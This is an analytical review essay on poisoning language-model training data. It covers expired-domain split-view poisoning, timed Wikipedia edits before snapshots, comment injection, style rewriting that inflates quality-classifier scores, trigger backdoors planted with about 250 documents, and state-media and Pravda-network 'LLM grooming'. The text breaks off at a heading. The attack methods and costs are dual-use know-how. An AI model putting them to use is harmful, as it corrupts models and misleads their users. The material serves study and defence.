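Some datasets, especially collections of captioned images, contain only web addresses, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images from the original sites. If a domain expires before then, whoever registers it next decides what the user receives. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the user get different content from the same address.

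They looked up which domains in ten datasets had expired and what it would cost to register them. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset. In LAION-400M, a set of 408 million captioned images, that is about 41,000 images. A budget of $1,000 would have bought more:

| Dataset | Release | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Minimum share for $1,000 |
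|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | 0.61% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But some of COYO-700M's domains had already expired on the day of its release, because its builders had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

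The team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have altered. They then trained an image model on a copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images swapped for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. For six of the ten targets, the model gave a chosen image the planned wrong label. In a similar test, a filter for sexual content wrongly flagged nine out of ten harmless images. The team also looked for real attacks on two of the datasets and found none.

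The paper's reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only on datasets that lack standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset from the past decade lacked them.

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can't change an old snapshot, but they can add new pages to the next one and may inherit the old site's weight. Common Crawl's host rankings change slowly, so the domain would probably keep much of its crawl budget for a while. Lists of rated sites have a similar weakness, because if a well-rated domain lapses, a developer who never updates the list will give its full weight to the next owner. Some of the sites in the Domain Quality Ratings already seem to be dead. Nobody seems to have counted the well-rated domains for sale, though the method Carlini and colleagues used would work for this too.

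### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

An attacker can also use a source's weight without owning the source. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and what they write can enter a corpus under Wikipedia's name. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but corpus builders usually work from periodic snapshots instead of the live site. Wikipedia's servers copy the articles in a regular order, so an attacker can predict roughly when each one will be copied. A false edit made shortly before then stays in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

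"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates how many Wikipedia articles an attacker could alter in a snapshot by editing each one shortly before it is copied. The researchers made no edits themselves. They predicted when the servers would copy each article, usually to within about 30 minutes, though the true time was uncertain by a similar amount. Over 18 months of edits, about 32% of volunteers' reversals of bad edits took more than an hour. From these figures, and allowing for edits made too late to be copied, the researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot.

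Of the 35 other languages Carlini and colleagues studied, 22 were more exposed than English. The median was 8.2%, and the range was 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing of the copy is easier to predict. The researchers don't expect anyone to reach these rates, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again on the few articles that mattered.

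How much this affects a model depends on Wikipedia's weight. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The same calculation works for the other mixes whose Wikipedia share is public:

| Training mix | Wikipedia's share | Share that timed edits could reach |
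|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 4.3% | 0.28% |
| GPT-3 | 3% | 0.20% |
| Chinchilla | 1% | 0.07% |
| Dolma 3, main run | 0.04% | 0.003% |

The same edits would reach about 100 times as large a share of OLMo's mix as of Dolma 3. However, machine-written questions and answers based on Wikipedia make up 3% of Dolma 3's midtraining mix. If false statements carried over into these, the affected share of that mix would be back up to 0.2%. All these figures are upper limits, because the 6.5% counts whole articles, and an article with one false sentence still consists mostly of its original text.

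### Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is only one site, but many ordinary websites also let strangers add text. A comment then enters the corpus as part of the host's page and gets the host's weight. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would happen by multiplying three probabilities:

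P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055

≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of crawled pages

The first number is the share of pages with comments among 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot. For the second, the team replaced the real comments in stored copies of such pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the program that extracts text for Dolma 3, and 71.9% of the inserted comments survived. The third combines the pass rates of Dolma 3's filters. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left.

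The 0.13% figure assumes that an attacker tries to comment on every crawled page, which nobody could do, so it is more useful as the chance that one attempt on a random page succeeds. At that rate, getting 250 altered documents into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would succeed about 4% of the time (0.719 × 0.055).

But many of those pages wouldn't accept the comment. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 let people post without an account. If the attacker couldn't post on any of the others, the 0.13% would fall to 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further, but Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites, so they couldn't measure this effect. They also tested only one set of filters.

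They point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is a little misleading, because the first figure is a share of the pages crawled and the second is a share of the pages kept. If pages without comments pass the filters about as often as pages with them, a comment on every possible page would affect about 2.4% of the pages kept (0.034 × 0.719), but each of those pages might contain only 37 words from the attacker.

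Whether a page passes the filters seems to depend on the rest of the page and hardly at all on the comment. Pages with the team's comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2%, a difference the team did not consider significant. The team also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to help them survive, but this made no significant difference either. A comment therefore gets its quality score, as well as its name, from its host.

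Buying advertisements doesn't work the same way. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it.

### Writing like a trusted source

A publisher with no access to a trusted site can still raise a page's quality score by changing its style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and told a language model to rewrite each one like a Wikipedia article while keeping the information the same. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

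| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after | Pages that crossed the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7% in the paper's abstract. The FineWeb-Edu filter normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text, so another 6% or 7% of pages would be a large addition. These were random pages, and many presumably contained nothing that a new style could make educational. Someone who wrote false history or health advice in this style from the start might get past the filter more often.

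A higher score isn't always a mistake, since a clearer page may be more useful in training. To check this, the team asked students to grade 100 documents by the criteria a language model had used to label the classifier's training examples. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's, so the classifier had probably learned from inflated grades. But the team chose documents whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

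In Dolma 3, a page's score affects both whether it is included and how often it appears. A change of style could in principle raise a page's weight from zero to one of the highest in the corpus. The rewriting experiment didn't test Dolma 3's classifier, though.

Quality classifiers also tend to give leaked benchmark samples very high scores, according to *Gaperon*, a report by Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) on a family of open French and English models. The team planted 35 benchmark samples in a web corpus to see how the classifiers would rank them. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring pages can therefore increase the share of leaked test questions in a corpus, even if nobody intends it.

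Quality classifiers may already have let benchmark questions into training data by favoring text in exam format. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which includes the filtered web text from DCLM, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some of the matches are false alarms, because a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere. The two corpora also differ in other ways, so the filter may explain only part of the increase. A preference for exam format would presumably also help a page of false answers, since the classifiers don't check the answers.

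Developers sometimes imitate trusted sources themselves, by having a language model paraphrase rough web text in the style of an encyclopedia to improve it. Graf and colleagues tested this step on pages containing malicious comments. When a comment claimed that one company or product was better than another, the claim survived in 65% of 300 documents, while strings of random characters survived in about 1%. Paraphrasing therefore removes crude attacks, but it can turn a stranger's comment into encyclopedic prose that is hard to distinguish from the publisher's own text.

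### How a weight multiplies an attack

The toy model of source weights shows what an attacker gains from a trusted source. With r = 10 trusted documents for the truth, u = 90 others for a falsehood and a weight of w = 20, the truth's share was 69%. Suppose an attacker now adds f documents with the falsehood to the trusted source. They get the weight w too, so the truth's share becomes

wr / (wr + wf + u)

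With five such documents, the share falls to 200 / (200 + 100 + 90), or 51%. A sixth would take it below half. If the attacker had put the five documents on ordinary sites, the share would have fallen only from 69% to 68%. The attacker would need 100 documents on ordinary sites to lower the share as much as five in the trusted source.

| Trusted documents | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 7 | w = 9 | w = 20 |
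|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 true | 10% | 31% | 44% | 50% | 69% |
| 10 true, 5 false | 10% | 27% | 36% | 40% | 51% |
| 5 true, 5 false | 5% | 15% | 22% | 25% | 34% |

The last row shows an attacker who changes five existing documents, as a Wikipedia editor could. This does more damage than adding five new ones because it also removes true statements. A weight of 20 is higher than the builders of Dolma 3 would allow, but the attack also lowers the truth's share at more realistic weights.

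In every row, the truth's share is still higher with a high weight than without one. But increasing w raises that share only if true documents are more common among the trusted documents on a question than among the others. Suppose 90 ordinary sites correctly describe a local event that the trusted source has never covered, and an attacker gets five false documents into the trusted source. The truth's share is 90/95, or 95%, without weighting, but 90/190, or 47%, at a weight of 20. An attacker would therefore do best to target subjects that trusted sources have neglected, even if less trusted ones cover them well.

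### How many documents an attack needs

The toy model counts only documents about one question and ignores the size of the rest of the corpus. This seems right for at least one kind of attack. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Here, the phrase made the model write gibberish.

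The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. In a second experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many hostile documents the model had seen, and very little on their share of the text.

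This doesn't mean that 250 documents can make a model believe any falsehood, because the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus. In the toy model, the hostile documents would make up 100% of the weighted statements about the phrase, however large the corpus grew. A false claim about a common vaccine would compete with many true documents, and a larger corpus would contain more of them. The number of documents needed to spread a false belief would therefore probably grow with the corpus, except in a data void.

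The documents were also much longer than a typical comment, averaging 1,680 tokens, and each contained at least 400 tokens of gibberish. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 to estimate how many pages an attacker would have to target, but 250 pages with one short comment each would contain much less of the attacker's text than those documents did.

Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was roughly

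Δ = C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that if the training loss varied smoothly with ε, a would normally be 2. A source weight that multiplied the share of bad text by 7 would then multiply the damage by 49. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. In their simplified model, a can be above or below 1, depending on how plentiful the data are. At 0.67, the same weight would multiply the damage by about 4, and at 1.5 by about 19.

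A developer might notice this kind of decline in ordinary tests. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. A false belief about one obscure subject could also go unnoticed because few tests would cover it.

### What later training removes

Developers train a model further before releasing it, which could weaken an attack on its pretraining data. Whether it does is important because, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out, anyone on the web can try to poison pretraining data, while attacks on later stages require access to part of the developer's pipeline.

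Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were hostile. They then trained the models to follow instructions and give helpful, safe answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the models write gibberish after a trigger, another made them repeat private instructions, and the third made them favour certain products and false claims without any trigger. The fourth, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were hostile.

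The attack on beliefs is the most relevant to truthfulness. It used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as the false claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. After training finished, the poisoned models preferred the attacker's version more often than clean models did, even on questions they hadn't seen.

Graf and colleagues repeated this test with three of the pairs, including Boeing and Airbus. For each pair, they used 40 short texts favouring one company, which made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They measured how often the model preferred that company on 20 new questions. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size.

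| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time at the highest rate, up from 52.5% for the clean model. After tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. With so few test questions, a difference of 2 or 3 points may be noise. These texts looked like a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. The team also tested versions without the labels, which looked more like ordinary prose. These had about the same effect on the largest model before tuning (+18.2 points) but almost no effect afterwards (−0.3 points).

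This is hard to reconcile with the persistent effect that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They divided their 0.1% among 100 pairs, so each pair got a much smaller share than in the high-rate runs of Graf and colleagues. The disagreement may be due to the different tuning data the two teams used. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on persistence inconclusive, and the question is still open after the newer results. Small experiments may also be a poor guide to commercial models, which get much more training after pretraining.

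### Repeated copies and distinct documents

When developers give a source a high weight, the model trains on its documents several times. If each repetition counted as much as a new document, an attacker using a source with a weight of 7 would need only 36 documents instead of the 250 in the gibberish attack. If repetitions had no effect, the attacker would still need 250. Deduplication wouldn't remove these repetitions, because developers apply the weights after removing duplicates.

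The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each extra pass is worth a fraction c of a new document. Then n documents with a weight of w have the same effect as

n × [1 + c × (w − 1)]

documents that the model reads once. At c = 0.5 and w = 7, the attacker would need 63 documents.

No published experiment seems to have measured c for hostile text, but results from Souly and colleagues offer some clues. When they packed many hostile documents into the same training step, the attack needed more of them to work. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor. Passes spread across a training run would provide separate updates, so repeating a hostile document might add a lot to its effect. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. A source used seven times in training could renew the effect before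 it faded.

In the training runs by Graf and colleagues, repeating the same texts more often shifted a model's preference further, but only up to a point. Their largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens. If each of the 40 texts was about 50 tokens long, the model was trained on each one roughly 260 times at the 0.001% rate, 2,600 times at 0.01% and 26,000 times at 0.1%. Before tuning, its preference had shifted by 11.2 points at the lowest rate, 18.7 at the middle one and 19.0 at the highest, so the last tenfold increase added only 0.3 points. Perhaps 40 texts can shift a model only so far, however often they are repeated. At the lowest rate, the smallest model was trained on each text about 13 times, which is closer to a realistic source weight, and its preference shifted by only 3 points.

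A direct test would compare a model trained on 36 hostile documents, each shown seven times, with a model trained on 252 different hostile documents, each shown once. The test should include a contested fact as well as a backdoor, because the result may differ when the training data also contains true statements on the same subject.

If repetitions count for less than new documents, weighting also helps honest sources less. At c = 0.5, a weight of 20 has the effect of 10.5. The truth's share in the toy model is then 54% without an attack and 42% with five false documents in the trusted source. An attacker can avoid repetition more easily than a newspaper. A newspaper may publish only one article about an event, while an attacker with a language model can write the same claim in twenty different ways.

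## Who gains when some sources count for more

An attacker has to get false text past a site's owner, a moderator or a filter, but a government that controls its own press can publish it directly. It can run one message in hundreds of free outlets, where crawlers will collect the copies. In six linked studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether this already affects language models (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026). They believe it does, and that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional.

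### Chinese state media in an open corpus

The first study started with two collections of Chinese text that the state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. The team searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was much higher for political subjects, reaching 24% for one keyword.

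When the team searched for the state's text and Chinese-language Wikipedia's text in the same way, the state's text had 12 times as many matches. A source weight of 7 for Wikipedia wouldn't close even that gap. The state's text had about 41 times as many matches as there were documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts copies of the state's text anywhere on the web and only the pages on Wikipedia's own site.

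Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so weighting by domain misses most of them. A developer who gave all those domains a weight of zero would still keep about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million documents. Some may not be copies of state media, since a page and a state article can both draw on a third text.

In the second study, the team looked for traces of the state's text in commercial models. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the text, but it doesn't show that the text affected their answers.

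### From training text to answers

Only the third study provides causal evidence about training, because it changed a model's training data and measured the result. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy of the model got scripted news, another got unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third got ordinary web pages from CulturaX. The team then trained every copy to follow instructions in English and asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to classify whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

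After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less, so part of the change comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

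The experiment shows that such text can change a model, but it doesn't measure how much the text has changed any commercial model. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese before, and the new documents came at the end of its training, when text tends to have the most influence. The judge also rated how favourable the answers were rather than their accuracy, so some favourable answers may be true.

In the fourth study, the team put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell which language each had come from. On questions about China, nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the country 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% on other subjects. When a language model was the judge, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude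 Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern in answers to questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Only the language of the questions changed in these two studies, so they show that language affects the answer, but not that state media caused the difference. Chinese writers may describe their own country more warmly without being told to, and a company's later training may work differently in each language.

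The sixth study, which is correlational, compared models' answers in English with their answers in the main languages of 37 countries. Each country was home to at least 70% of its main language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so those languages don't just make answers more favourable to every government. Still, countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and the researchers didn't trace state text into the training data for these countries.

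Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. Their argument is convincing for China, where they found the text in a corpus and showed that it can change a model, but weaker for the 37 other countries. Most of the models they tested are now old, but they report similar results from repeating the second, fourth and sixth studies on the newest models available when the paper came out.

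Accurate information can also reach models this way. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the team found signs that public health agencies influence models too. The team expects an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and is spoken mainly in one country.

### Independent publishers leave and state media stay

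Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, and a similar gap has opened among state-funded media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for pages from state media. They used the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets under state editorial control, such as Russia's RT, from independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC.

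In the English corpus, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came after mid-2024, when the number of independent pages fell several-fold because publishers had opted out of crawling, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. To restore an even balance, a developer would have to give the remaining independent pages a weight of about 13, nearly twice the limit on repetition in Dolma 3.

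State media together made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the effect on most subjects is probably small. The share is much larger in some other languages. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Language | State media's share of pages | Controlled outlets' share of those pages | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
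| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The label "controlled" describes who runs an outlet, not how accurate it is. In 2025 the database moved the US agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia from independent to controlled, so controlled text in a language may come from a government other than the one that rules its speakers. With the 2022 labels, the rise in the English corpus is from 33% to 82%. A single rating decision can therefore change the apparent make-up of a corpus, and it would change a model's training mix if a developer used the labels as weights.

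The count also misses state text copied onto other sites. Chinese state outlets and similar outlets supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, while the search for matching text in CulturaX found 1.64%. The two corpora differ, but such copies probably explain much of the gap.

### Pages made for crawlers

Some publishers seem to write for crawlers. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) puts the network at about 182 domains aimed at 74 countries. The sites publish a lot of text but attract few readers, which is one reason researchers suspect that the text is meant for AI systems. The suspected tactic, called LLM grooming, is to publish large numbers of claims in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.

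In April 2026 DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in the United States, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, the first audit of the Pravda network's presence in Common Crawl. The audit found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a full list of its pages, which helps crawlers find them.

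A monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if one crawl contained all 40,000 articles, they would make up 0.002% of it. Their share could be much larger among pages about one Ukrainian village or one minor politician, which is the share that matters in the toy model. DFRLab didn't check how many of the articles survive developers' filters. If they passed at the 7.2% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for ordinary pages with comments, about 2,900 would remain.

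DFRLab also looked for propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The test couldn't cover most Pravda articles because they didn't exist yet when the model's training data ended in December 2023. But the model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in a year, and a corpus like FineWeb could have kept several of these copies.

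The model reproduced less text from other campaigns. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the pages DFRLab tested. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built pages that load their text with JavaScript, so Common Crawl saved them without the text. Common Crawl did save the text of Glassbridge's paid press releases, and the model could reproduce one from Chinese state television.

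DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. There is good evidence that RT's text got in, but for Pravda the audit shows only that the text is available to anyone who trains on Common Crawl. A model that can recite an article from its first sentence also may not repeat the article's claims when a user asks an ordinary question, and DFRLab didn't compare the two.

Leaked documents give some evidence of intent. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for spreading disinformation. One plan for Germany states that the agency had created 200,000 web pages, and sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. A proposal for Armenia, dated less than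 two months before the country's June 2026 election, called for a copy of Wikipedia with Russian narratives added to the most-read pages. It also included a page that would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes.

The Bloomberg reporters used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the files existed. They also found three Armenian sites with pages copied from Wikipedia. The hosting company suspended these sites two days after the election. The plans look genuine, but they show what the agency promised rather than what it achieved, and a contractor that has to meet targets may well exaggerate. A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that copies could last without enough editors to keep them current.

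A copy of Wikipedia would gain little from weights attached to domain names, because it would start as an unrated site, but it could gain much more from a quality classifier that rewards encyclopedic style. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank whose site might do well even under a score based on accuracy. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies of text from elsewhere, much of it real scholarship. A rater who sampled the articles could have found most of them sound, though the site published them alongside a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The campaign reached few people, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it was aimed at training data.

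### Training or live search

Most evidence that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda comes from chatbots that search the web while they answer. Through search, a false claim can reach the user without affecting the model's parameters. Source weights in pretraining can't remove a page from live search results, although a model trained on more reliable data may be less likely to repeat false claims it finds there.

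Alarm over grooming began largely with a 2025 NewsGuard test in which ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also reports that ChatGPT and Gemini used material from the network. Neither result shows how the claims got into the answers. The links DFRLab found on Wikipedia are a more plausible route into training, because an editor who relies on a Pravda article can bring its claims into a source many developers trust.

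A simpler explanation is a data void, in which only Kremlin-aligned sites discuss an event and a search engine has nothing else to return. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of this with Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The researchers built questions from claims that such sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers to questions about contested or false claims.

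| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all answers that presented the claim as true, which was about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Those rates apply only to subjects chosen for their lack of coverage. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which the report says didn't happen. Mistral gave eight differently worded answers, sometimes saying the capture had happened and sometimes finding no evidence for it. The claim dated from July 2026 and the answers from about a month later, so live search almost certainly supplied the claim.

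The researchers also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit. If the result holds up, the claims may have reached the model through sites not on the list, just as most of the Chinese state text in CulturaX came from outside official domains.

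*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where better ones were available, so data voids can't fully explain the citations. The most likely explanation is that the assistants tend to cite sources in the language of the question, and the Russian state controls much of the Russian-language press.

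The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the rest went to state media and institutions that operate openly. Citations of hostile sources also didn't increase before the election, though they might have in a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, so a citation of a hostile source is a poor indicator that an answer is false. But the assistants rarely told users that a source belonged to a state.

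Other tests of live search had similar results. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers from four chatbots, and more often when the question favoured Russia. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues let four models consult either Wikipedia or state media. Wikipedia made the answers more accurate in seven of eight set-ups, judged against Wikipedia itself, while state media made them less accurate in eight of sixteen. Companies now try to influence such searches for commercial clients too, a trade that Euronews (2026) calls generative engine optimisation.

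Current evidence suggests that most of the Pravda network content users have seen came through live search. Evidence of an effect through training is stronger for ordinary state media, which have published openly for years, than for sites built to mislead language models. The search studies didn't measure training effects, so they can't rule them out. To test for such effects directly, researchers could turn search off, ask models about false claims that only the network had published, and compare answers from models trained before and after the pages appeared.

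### Filtering Russian state media

The Latvian company Tilde has already acted on these concerns in building a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, described in *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026). Tilde gave zero weight to domains under EU sanctions, domains that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network. It still found a great deal of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics by vocabulary and removed the roughly 5% that were about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects.

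Their argument for treating Russian differently rests on Russian law. Since 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine. Apparent agreement on the Russian web is partly the result of silencing people who disagree, so the number of documents that support a claim is a poor measure of how many people believe it. A developer who doesn't reweight the corpus lets Russian censors set the proportions of views in it. This is the strongest reason for having reliability lists, because it shows that unweighted text isn't neutral either.

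The topic filter selects documents by subject, so it would remove an exiled journalist's report on the war along with a Kremlin press release. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. The filter could also create a data void in the model, which would then have to rely on text in other languages or on live search to answer Russian-language questions about the war.

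Nobody knows whether the filtering worked, because the team couldn't afford to train a second model without it and hasn't tested the finished model for political bias. The team also describes compliance with the sanctions as a legal duty. The EU rules it cites ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, but the team doesn't explain why training a model on that content would count as either.

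### Whose judgement decides

TildeOpen's blocklist lets a government regulator help decide what a model is trained on. Many people would trust Latvia's regulator with that more than Russia's, but the mechanism is the same, and a developer in an authoritarian country could use an official list to remove the opposition press. Private raters avoid government control, but publishers and readers can't vote them out. If several developers buy the same ratings, a rater's mistake about one newspaper affects all their models.

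Established publishers gain from any list that records past reliability. Suppose a rated newspaper with a weight of 4 and an unrated local site with a weight of 1 publish the same number of articles about a council decision. The newspaper supplies 80% of the weighted text. If the two disagree, the model will probably repeat the newspaper's account, even if the local reporter was the only one at the meeting. The local site could catch up by publishing four times as much, which a propaganda network can do easily but few small newsrooms can afford.

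New sites have the same disadvantage until a rater reviews them, and sites in smaller languages may wait years because most ratings cover English. Reliability ratings would help most in these languages, such as Belarusian and Khmer, because state media hold the largest share of the text there. A former State Department official told Baker and Bengani that AI companies may not have enough specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of training data.

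### The conflict over NewsGuard

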